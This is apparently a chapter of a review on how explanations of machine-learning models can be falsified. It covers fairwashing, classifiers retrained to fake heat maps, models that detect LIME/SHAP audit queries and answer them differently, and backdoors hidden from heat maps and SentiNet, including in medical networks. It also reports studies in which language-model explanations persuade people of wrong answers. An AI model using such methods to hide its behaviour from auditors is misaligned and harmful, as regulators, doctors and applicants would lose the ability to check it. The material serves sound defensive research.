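This description fits the concept bottleneck attacks. The X-ray model did compute a high score for bone spurs and base its grade on that score, so the explanation was faithful to the model but wrong about the knee. In the TCAV attack, by contrast, the new explanation was false about the classifier itself. The attack changed neither the classifier nor the zebra photographs, so the classifier used stripes exactly as before.

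An attack on the explanation is harder to detect than an attack on the decision, even when the explanation remains faithful, because accuracy tests can't detect it if the answers stay right. People also use explanations to catch a network's mistakes, but an explanation is a poor safeguard if the same small changes can falsify it.

Adding concepts does not always make a network more fragile. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated pictures of birds. The concept models kept their answers more often than the ordinary ones when an attacker altered the latent vector behind the picture, but less often when the attacker altered the bird's attributes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concepts change where a network is sensitive, not how robust it is in general. They studied concept layers added to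 finished networks, and real photographs might give different results.

The objection also limits what we can conclude from the attacks about everyday use. All of them except the simple attack on the wine map require access to the model, a close substitute or many examples of its output. A 66 per cent success rate for an attacker with that access does not mean that two-thirds of concepts are wrong in ordinary photographs.

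### What robust training achieves and costs

Sinha and colleagues tried to protect concept models with adversarial training, using images altered to make the concept scores as wrong as possible. They combined this with joint training and with a hybrid method that trains only the concept predictor for the first half of training and the whole model for the second half.

| Training | Bird concepts erased | Error in naming birds | X-ray concepts erased | Error in arthritis grade |
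|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 19% | 62% | 0.38 |
| Joint, with adversarial training | 32% | 27% | 5% | 0.44 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 21% | 54% | 0.40 |
| Hybrid, with adversarial training | 23% | 28% | 1% | 0.45 |

For the X-rays, this looks like a reasonable trade, since the attack almost stopped working and the error in the grade rose by 0.05 or 0.06. The trade was worse for the bird model, which made roughly a third more mistakes with hybrid training, while the attacker could still erase almost a quarter of the targeted concepts. Its accuracy still fell less than that of Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks, which lost about 20 percentage points.

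A defence against one attack may not protect against another. Without adversarial training, attackers could add new concepts equal in number to 31 per cent of those the hybrid bird model originally found. Adversarial training reduced this figure only to 23 per cent.

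## How can changing the model or its data falsify an explanation?

An attacker who perturbs inputs has to prepare each one separately. Someone who can change the model or its training data can make its explanations misleading for every input, or only for inputs that contain a chosen trigger. In most such experiments, the model stays about as accurate as before, so an ordinary performance test would not reveal the change.

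### Who could do it, and why?

The model's developer is the most obvious person who might falsify its explanations. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a company whose model predicts people's incomes. Regulators will test the model's accuracy and use explanations to check whether it relies on race. If the company finds that it does, it could retrain the model to hide the problem instead of fixing it.

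A supplier could also falsify a model's explanations. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2022) points out that companies commonly pay outside platforms to train their models because training takes a lot of computing power. Whoever trains a model can build a backdoor into it. Many prototype and concept networks start from a pretrained encoder, so the encoder's supplier is in a similar position.

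Other attackers may only be able to add or alter training examples. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), this is the most common way to plant a backdoor. The changes can be small, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' JPEG experiment, where they only compressed some of the training photographs.

A developer who also produces the explanations could display false ones without changing the model. Changing the model helps a developer mislead people when somebody else, such as a regulator, runs the explanation software.

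### Fairwashing

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) defines fairwashing as the risk that someone explains an unfair black-box model with a fairer one. The black box need not change. *Fairwashing* (2019), which introduced the idea, presents an algorithm that searches many short lists of if-then rules for ones that agree closely with the unfair model but score well on a measure of fairness.

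Suppose a bank's model approves 60 out of 100 men and 40 out of 100 women. A list of rules might disagree with the model about ten people, refusing five men it approved and approving five women it refused. The rules match the model in 95 per cent of cases, but they show a gap in approval rates of 10 percentage points instead of 20. An auditor who sees only the rules and their high fidelity would think the bank much fairer than it is.

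Aïvodji and colleagues found that such rules also work for people who were not in the group used to choose them. A company could therefore prepare one set of rules and use it to justify later decisions. Rules made for one black box could also be used for another. The researchers conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect in practice.

Fairwashing can work even with true statements. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan with twice the income, and leave out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. Both counterfactuals may be correct, but the bank would be omitting the one that gives the applicant grounds to complain.

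### Retraining a model to change its heat maps

Heo and colleagues retrained finished classifiers with the loss

L = L_C + λ·L_F

L_C penalises wrong answers, L_F penalises heat maps that differ from the ones the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. The original explanation for an income classifier gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining, the explanation hid this, while accuracy stayed essentially the same.

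They also retrained three image classifiers so that explanations would highlight the border of every picture, whatever it showed. With Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, this worked on 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 test images. In another experiment, they tried to swap the explanations for elephants and fire engines in pictures that contained both. This succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with one classifier and almost never with another. The classifiers' accuracy typically fell by about two percentage points.

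The new heat maps would be accurate if retraining had changed which pixels the classifier used. Heo and colleagues checked this for one classifier by disturbing pixels in the order of importance given by each heat map. The pixels from the original heat map mattered almost exactly as much to the retrained classifier as to the original. Disturbing the pixels from the new heat map did less harm than disturbing random ones. The retrained classifier was still using the old pixels, so the new heat map was false.

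The attack is possible because accuracy depends on which side of the decision boundary each image falls, whereas these heat maps depend on how steeply the output changes around the image. Many models can classify the same images identically but have very different slopes. Averaging the heat maps of many noisy copies of an image made the attack harder. Producing convincing false maps then reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, even when a classification counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five labels.

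### Models that behave well when questioned

LIME and SHAP explain a decision without looking inside the model. They make many altered copies of a record, ask the model about each, and fit a weighted sum to its answers. The weights show how much each feature supposedly mattered. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered copies are easy to tell apart from real records. They used this to build a two-faced model:

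e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is a biased classifier that uses only race or sex, and ψ is a harmless one that uses an unrelated feature. Decisions about real people come from f, but LIME and SHAP mostly query ψ.

The table shows how often the attack removed race or sex from first place in the explanation. The last column is for the models built to deceive SHAP, which sometimes failed to recognise real records and so used ψ for them. The models built to deceive LIME always gave the same decisions as f.

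| Data | Feature f used | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions as f (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | Race | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | Sex | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The attacker has to know roughly how the auditor will create the altered copies. Models designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, and those designed to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

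### Making counterfactuals look fair

*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) examines counterfactual explanations, which auditors can use to compare groups. For example, if women have to change much more than men to get a loan, the model may be unfair.

Many counterfactual searches start from the person's own record and lower a loss step by step until no small change lowers it further, so they may miss a better solution elsewhere. Slack and colleagues trained a model in which the search ends far from an ordinary record but close to a slightly shifted one. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year gave him a much easier route to a loan. A dishonest lender could apply the shift only to the people it favours.

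The test used data on violent crime, where a community benefits from a low-risk prediction. It measured the distance between a community's record and its counterfactual.

| Model | Mostly Black communities | Other communities | Other communities, after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.7 | 19.1 | 21.4 |
| Manipulated | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |

An auditor who did not know about the shift would think the manipulated model was fairer than the ordinary one, even though it can offer the favoured communities a route that requires 20 times less change. Its accuracy was 80.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 for the ordinary model. The 20-fold reduction was the most successful case; with three other search methods the shift reduced the required change by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and on loan data by a factor of about two.

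Every counterfactual here is true, since the model would change its answer, but the auditor wrongly assumes that the search found the easiest change. When Slack and colleagues added random noise to the search's starting point, the advantage fell from 20-fold to 1.2-fold, and the manipulated model was only 75 per cent accurate.

### Backdoors that hide from heat maps

A heat map usually helps reveal a backdoor, because it tends to highlight the trigger that caused the wrong answer. Noppel and colleagues, however, trained image classifiers so that the trigger produced a false explanation as well as a wrong answer. The trigger was a white square with a black border, covering 1.6 per cent of the picture.

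In a red-herring attack, the trigger changes the answer and makes the heat map point somewhere else. In a full disguise, the trigger changes the answer but leaves the heat map as it would be without the trigger. In both attacks, the trigger produced the chosen answer more than 99 per cent of the time. On pictures without the trigger, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original 91.9 per cent.

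The disguise also defeated SentiNet, a security tool that cuts out the region a heat map highlights and pastes it into other pictures to see whether it changes their labels. A test based on SentiNet's measurements correctly identified whether a picture had a trigger at least 97 per cent of the time for the ordinary backdoor, but at most 66 per cent of the time for the disguised one. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

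Noppel and colleagues also attacked a detector of malicious Android apps, using a set of web addresses as the trigger. The detector classified every malicious app that contained these addresses as harmless. The top ten features in the explanation were almost always the ten harmless ones the researchers had chosen.

A backdoor designed for one heat-map method generally did not fool the others, so comparing several methods might expose it. Noppel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train against several methods at once, but did not try it. The 2023 survey describes a backdoor by Viering and others in which the model normally gives false explanations and the trigger restores the true ones, so a dishonest developer could keep using the true explanations.

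### False pictures of what a unit detects

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a single unit in a network responds to. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit that can tell photographs from these artificial images. The attack on LIME and SHAP uses the same principle. A unit with this circuit might respond to feathers in photographs, while its visualisation shows the Mona Lisa. When they added the circuit to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

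Geirhos and colleagues concede that such an attack "may rarely be plausible". But they found that even networks nobody has tampered with process these artificial images and photographs largely along different paths, so the artificial ones may be a poor guide to how a network handles real inputs.

Someone who inspected the network's structure could find an added circuit. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the network's parameters. They left the unit's response to ordinary photographs almost unchanged, but reshaped it for the artificial images that the program passes through on its way from noise to the attacker's picture. In that region, the response to an image q is approximately

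C − (γ/2)·‖t − q‖²

where t is the attacker's picture and C and γ are constants. This is a smooth hill with its peak at t. If the program's step size is ε, each step covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. With a fraction of 0.1, only about 0.5 per cent of the distance is left after 50 steps.

In small networks, the result was an almost perfect copy of the attacker's picture. In a larger one, it reproduced a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not their arrangement. Bareeva and colleagues also changed the visualisation of an "assault rifle" feature in CLIP, the encoder that supplies the scores for many concept bottleneck models. A developer who used such pictures to inspect the encoder before building on it could misjudge what it detects.

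### Classifying birds by their likeness to cars

A prototype network's explanation is part of the model's own calculation, so we might expect it to be harder to falsify than heat maps, LIME, SHAP and feature visualisations, which describe a model from the outside. Baniecki and Biecek tested this with two attacks.

They used one of them on ProtoViT, a bird classifier that works much like ProtoPNet. Each of its prototypes consists of up to four small patches. To score a new photograph, the network adds up the cosine similarities between these patches and patches of the photograph, so the highest possible score is 4. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT uses a projection step to tie each prototype to real patches from the training photographs.

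Baniecki and Biecek used photographs of cars instead of birds for this step. Using them during otherwise normal training reduced accuracy considerably. They got better results by starting with a network trained on birds, replacing each prototype with the most similar car patch, and then retraining the final weights. They also tried the attack with 13 kinds of birds outside the 200 species the network had to identify. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

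| Encoder | Normal prototypes | Other birds, after the attack | Cars, used in training | Cars, after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny (5 million parameters) | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small (22 million) | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 (12 million) | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |

When the network compared birds with cars, it lost only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with the best encoder and 6.7 with the smallest. The best encoder's 85.7 per cent was close to the 85.8 per cent that the ProtoViT paper reported for the normal version, so a buyer who compared the two figures would have no reason for suspicion.

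The attack works because the final step needs only similarity scores that differ between species. Suppose latent vectors have two entries and a prototype points at 20 degrees. A patch from the right species points at 15 degrees and one from a rival species at 80 degrees. Their cosine similarities to the prototype are about 1.00 and 0.50. If a car patch at 30 degrees replaces the prototype, the similarities become about 0.97 and 0.64. The right species still scores higher, and retraining the final weights can compensate for much of the reduction in the gap. Thousands of car photographs often include a patch that points in roughly the right direction.

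According to one explanation, the network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. In other explanations, it matched blue parts of birds with blue parts of cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that guesses about what the network noticed in such matches are unreliable.

The car explanations are faithful in one respect, since the altered network does compare birds with those patches, but they explain almost nothing about why the bird belongs to its species. This shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a network's prototypes are meaningful. It doesn't prove that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the car patches that best preserved the original comparisons.

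A whole car in a bird guide would be easy to notice, but small patches of black door or orange paint are harder to spot. The version with other birds may be more dangerous, because its pictures would not look out of place.

PIP-Net is not vulnerable to this attack because it has no separate prototype vectors to project or replace. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that someone could still find another way to make its prototypes uninformative.

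### Backdoors in medical prototype networks

Baniecki and Biecek did manage to put backdoors into PIP-Net. They trained it to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then continued training with extra copies of the images that contained a trigger and had the opposite label. The trigger was one of four small patterns in any of the four corners. Leaving out two terms that keep many prototypes in use, the loss was

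L = L_C + a·D + b·D_T

L_C penalises answers that differ from the labels. D measures how much the explanations of ordinary images differ from the original network's, and D_T measures the same for images with the trigger. The constants a and b weight these terms.

If b is large, the explanation has to stay almost the same while the answer changes, which disguises the attack. If b is zero, the explanation of a triggered image can change freely and may become a red herring, showing convincing but irrelevant evidence for the wrong answer.

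Across both attacks, two sets of images and three encoders, the trigger changed about 85 per cent of predictions. On average, explanations of triggered images differed from the original network's explanations more than explanations of ordinary images did. The difference was 1.3 times as large in the disguised attack and 26 times as large in the red-herring attack, where it ranged from about 4.5 to 88 times. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-T, the encoder that was easiest to attack.

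| Attack | Images | Accuracy before and after | Predictions changed by the trigger | Increase in explanation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise | Skin | 87.6%, 87.5% | 91.0% | 1.2 times |
| Disguise | Bone | 82.6%, 80.2% | 83.6% | 1.3 times |
| Red herring | Skin | 87.6%, 87.6% | 97.3% | 39 times |
| Red herring | Bone | 82.6%, 82.2% | 95.8% | 88 times |

With the other encoders, the loss of accuracy on ordinary images was sometimes larger, up to 6.4 points.

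Baniecki and Biecek suggest that the backdoor works because no prototype represents the trigger, so the network matches it with another. One such match can be enough to change the answer. Suppose a lesion has 1.8 points for benign and 1.5 for malignant. If the trigger adds 0.3 to the score of a prototype with a weight of 2 for malignant, the malignant total rises to 2.1. The doctor sees one more plausible patch of skin and a different diagnosis. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation doesn't reveal that the trigger in the corner raised the score.

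This was harder than hiding a trigger from a heat map for a single answer, because PIP-Net shows evidence for every class. A doctor who checked why the lesion did not count as benign might find the trigger, so the attack has to control the explanations for all classes at once.

Looking through the network's full set of prototypes would not immediately expose the backdoor either, because developers illustrate each prototype with the images that match it best, and normally none of those images contains the trigger. PIP-Net's option of declining to answer did not work as intended in these experiments. The medical networks accepted about 65 per cent of bird photographs as familiar, and they never declined to answer.

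The attack sometimes failed because certain triggers, or triggers in a particular corner, either did not change the answer or showed up in the explanation as important. An attacker could avoid those triggers, but a defender would have to come across one by chance.

### What difference does the encoder make?

Most of these attacks do not depend on a latent encoder. The heat maps that Heo et al. and Noppel et al. falsified come directly from the classifier, and LIME and SHAP use only the classifier's inputs and outputs. The counterfactual searches that Slack et al. manipulated ran on the original features. This includes the one described as guided by prototypes, because its prototypes in this study were real records with a favourable prediction. Replacing every encoder with something readable would therefore not rule out falsified explanations.

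Some methods that do use encoders may share these weaknesses. Latent-CF also moves downhill from a starting point, so a model trained to have misleading dips might deceive it too. Its decoder could make such deception harder by keeping the search near realistic records. Slack and colleagues did not test searches in latent space.

Baniecki and Biecek's attacks depend directly on the encoder. ProtoViT can use a car door to classify birds because similarity is only an angle between two latent vectors, and nobody can say what that angle ought to be. If a classifier compared birds by measured wing length and beak colour, anyone could see that a car door has neither. Likewise, the trigger can raise the score of a skin prototype because no one can trace how the encoder produced that score.

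These experiments do not test an attacker who supplies and controls only the encoder. Baniecki and Biecek's attacker changes the prototypes or retrains the whole network, and Noppel and colleagues' attacker controls the entire training process. It is unclear whether a backdoor in a pretrained encoder would survive and stay hidden after an honest developer trained prototypes or concepts on top of it.

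### Are labelled concepts harder to attack?

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models where security matters. These models have no projection step, and human labels fix what each concept should mean, so an attacker cannot replace "wing bars" with a car door. A backdoor should also be easier to notice than it would be from a highlighted patch of skin, which doesn't specify what the model detected. If a trigger makes a concept bottleneck model predict a red throat, a user can look at the bird and see that its throat is white.

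They argued for this but did not test it, and leakage is a reason to doubt it. In the earlier example, "blue wings" scores of 0.83 and 0.79 led to different predicted species. A backdoor that changed one score to the other would change the prediction while every displayed concept remained correct. Rounding the scores to yes or no would prevent this, but the attacker would still have other methods if several concepts were borderline.

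The argument is weaker still for models that get their concepts from CLIP or a language model, because no person has labelled the images. Baniecki and Biecek themselves note that the step that automatically generates and labels concepts could be attacked. Whoever controls that step can influence the concept names and which images count as examples of them.

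## Would people notice a misleading explanation?

Baniecki and Biecek's case for labelled concepts depends on people checking a model's output. But in experiments, people often accept an explanation even when the answer it supports is wrong.

### How often people accept wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 950 online workers, 50 per study. They tested four ways of explaining image classifiers. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show prototypes. All four explained bird classifications, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

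In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible answers to the same picture and had to choose the right answer, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The last column of the table covers only pictures the network classified correctly.

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right answer chosen from four |
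|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for existing beliefs. When the network was wrong, people shown heat maps for four answers picked the right one only 26 to 32 per cent of the time.

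ProtoPNet's explanations carried some information, since people accepted correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones. But some participants may have trusted the predictions because they expected a computer to be right. The study had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of their trust came from the explanations.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For ProtoPNet, the correlations were negative, at −0.25 and −0.52, but too uncertain to show a real relationship.

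*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and could not see the networks' similarity scores. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full versions overwhelming. ProtoPNet's full explanation of a prediction has ten prototypes, each with a source photograph, a heat map, a score and a weight. Seeing the scores would have helped participants work out the network's prediction, but not whether it was correct.

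People valued the explanations anyway. On average, they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

### Explanations designed to win trust

The wrong predictions in HIVE were ordinary errors, but Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested explanations they had designed to mislead. They first asked 47 law students what a model that advises judges on bail should consider. The students most often wanted it to use previous jail time and missed court dates, and most often rejected race and gender.

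Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite. They produced three sets of if-then rules that matched its output in 97 to 99 per cent of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Students who trusted the model |
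|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First set of rules | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second set of rules | No | No | 70% |
| Third set of rules | No | Yes | 88% |

Rules that don't include race can match a model that uses it if other facts about a person, such as postcode, are closely related to race. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value, so a rule based on one perfectly matches a model that uses the other.

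Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The students could hardly have noticed the deception, because nothing they saw contradicted the rules. They trusted the model despite a warning that the rules described correlations rather than causes.

Six other students could explore the model by requesting further explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. But the sample is tiny, and the software gave them truthful explanations, which a dishonest provider's software might not.

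### Written explanations

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave school leavers difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. The last column shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

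| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. Reasoning texts made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones, so they did help people tell the two apart. Each acceptance figure rests on only about 100 judgements, and even the apparent benefit of seeing arguments for both sides could be due to chance.

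The helpfulness ratings are better evidence of whether people can recognise a faithful explanation. People rated the one-sided arguments as the best account of how R1 reached its answer, even though a different language model wrote them after R1 had answered and they had no connection to R1's process. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones.

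*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 205 people each saw 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. A language model had written a persuasive explanation for every answer. When people said they were relying on the explanation, their average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they were relying on what they already knew, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The explanations that best preserved trust in wrong answers tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone.

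Fan and colleagues had no group without explanations either. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) compared explanations with labels alone in a study of 1,192 participants. False explanations persuaded people more than either false labels alone or honest explanations.

Language models' explanations are usually less misleading than this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions generally help others predict what the models will do. For the most advanced models, about 7 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion, compared with about 15 per cent for two small models. The predictors were also language models, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed the bad explanations.

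### The viewer supplies the reason

Knowing the subject helps people spot wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found that, in the group that saw no explanations, people who said they already knew the solution judged the AI's answer correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent for the others. But an expert on birds may still not know why an encoder gave two patches similar vectors.

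The display leaves that reason out, so the viewer has to fill it in. Elhadri and colleagues describe a ProtoPNet that estimates house prices in a neighbourhood from pictures. Its prototypes are large patches that each contain several things. One viewer might decide that the trees indicate an expensive area and another that the parked cars do, and nothing in the display would show either of them to be wrong.

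Confirmation bias is hard to correct here. A rule such as "refuse anyone who earns less than 30,000" can be disproved by a single approved applicant with a lower income. The claim "these two patches are similar" can't be tested this way unless someone specifies how they are similar.

Labels and sentences seem more specific, but people may still assume that a true statement about the input also describes what caused the answer, especially if they read an NLA's text as the model's thoughts.

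### Birds and skin lesions

People have a fair chance of spotting an absurd match in pictures of birds, such as a head matched with a stomach. A false explanation is harder to spot for a skin lesion, because the doctor expects to see patches of discoloured skin and the false explanation can show them, as Baniecki and Biecek's backdoors did.

The doctor may also be using the system because the diagnosis is uncertain. A biopsy could later show whether the diagnosis was right, but not whether the network based it on the highlighted patch. A network that reached the right diagnosis by relying on an artefact in the image would pass this check.

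Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers about one point less on easy questions than on hard ones. Trust in wrong answers stayed especially high in fact-based subjects such as medicine. The participants came from a university and an online work platform, and doctors would presumably do better on medical questions. But their expertise would help them more in judging the diagnosis than in judging how the encoder reached it.

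### When the explainer has something to hide

So far, the main problem has been that the reader of an explanation lacks information. A second problem is that the person providing the explanation may not want the reader to have that information. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations, such as a company and doctors who both want its diagnostic tool to work, from adversarial ones, such as a bank and an applicant who suspects it of discrimination, where the two sides want different things.

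Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot settle such a dispute, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Several explanations may be equally defensible, and the bank can choose among them. It can select the explanation method and its settings, the data used for comparison, and even the model:

- In a German credit data set with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
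- Two models trained on the same diabetes data agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but could give different explanations for a case on which they agreed.
- For a breast cancer data set, the explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

The bank's choice of encoder can also change the explanation. In the loan experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the choice of autoencoder determined whether the counterfactuals lowered or raised the average debt-to-income ratio.

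An outside examiner can check whether the explanations match the model only if she can submit cases to it. Bordt and colleagues argue that if she has this access, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. For instance, she could compare approval rates for men and women on records she chooses.

This argument is strongest when a company claims that its model does not use a particular feature, such as race. The models that Slack and colleagues built could hide their use of race from LIME and SHAP, but they still used it in predictions about real people. A test on realistic records could reveal the unequal treatment, whatever the explanations showed.

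Even then, the explanations have some use. If a bank tells an applicant that an extra 10,000 euros of income would have secured the loan, someone can check that claim. The bank may have concealed an easier way to qualify, but if the same model still refuses the applicant at the higher income, the applicant has evidence against the bank.

Direct tests also miss problems. An examiner will find a difference between two groups only if she thinks to compare them, and she is unlikely to discover a backdoor without its trigger. An explanation can help her decide what to test, as when a prototype showed that a skin-lesion network was relying on coloured patches. The evidence then comes from the test, so it matters less who supplied the explanation.

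Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research on this. Baniecki and Biecek's attacks have since shown that prototype networks, at least, do not offer that protection. The expectation remains more plausible for short rules about features people can read, because those rules apply to the facts directly, without an encoder.

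### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act lets people demand an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk AI system if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers areas such as recruitment and credit, but not critical infrastructure. The organisation using the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

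The article names no explanation method and does not require anyone to test whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour. A court could decide that a false explanation is not meaningful, but it would still need a way to establish that the explanation was false. The article also concerns the decision as a whole, so an organisation might comply by truthfully stating how it used a score, without explaining how the model calculated it.

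It is unclear when people can start using this right. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems in these areas. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that the original date still holds. However, the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that the right does not yet cover any system. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the new date as applying to the high-risk systems themselves.

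According to Legal 500, the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a warning from Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, that a hiring system could therefore remain outside it indefinitely.

Data protection law applies to some automated decisions, but Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in it. Under official guidance, organisations should find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but they don't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

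### Possible abuse and observed abuse

Slack and colleagues, Lakkaraju and Bastani, and Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone could mislead people with explanations, but they all manipulated models or explanations of their own for research. Their success rates don't measure how often companies or criminals deceive real applicants or patients. Unintended errors are better documented, such as the unsupported claims from the NLAs that Anthropic released for others to use.

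A small number of reported cases would be only weak evidence that deliberate abuse is rare, because a manipulated model can pass ordinary accuracy tests. If a company misleads people only by choosing which true counterfactuals to show them, an applicant who sees a single explanation cannot recognise the pattern. Applicants might detect it by pooling the decisions and explanations they received, a form of outside scrutiny that Bordt and colleagues also consider.

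## What could replace an opaque encoder, or check it?

Applicants would have less need to pool their explanations if they could read the model that made the decisions. Some researchers therefore want to remove the opaque parts. Others keep the encoder, often because they need it for images or language, and test the explanations it helps to produce.

### Models that need no explainer

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, made the best-known case for removal. She argues that an explanation of a black box can never be completely faithful, because it would then compute everything the black box computes, and people could use it instead. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong. A separate explainer also leaves developers with two models to debug instead of one.

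Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from one Florida county, an algorithm called CORELS found three rules that are about as accurate. They predict an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or
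- someone with more than three earlier offences.

Anyone can see that the first rule treats men and women differently, and can object to it. Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of wrong answers + λ × number of rules

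If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1 per cent of the training cases to be included. The search is hard in general, but it took less than a minute on the Florida data.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than opaque ones, at least for tables of meaningful features, though many developers assume they must be. In her work predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained more from finding and correcting problems in the data, which readable models made easier.

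She also offers a general reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. A limited amount of data usually permits many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of models probably includes a readable one. This argument is plausible but not a proof. Having many similarly accurate models to choose from also helps people who want to mislead, as Heo and colleagues showed with their falsified heat maps.

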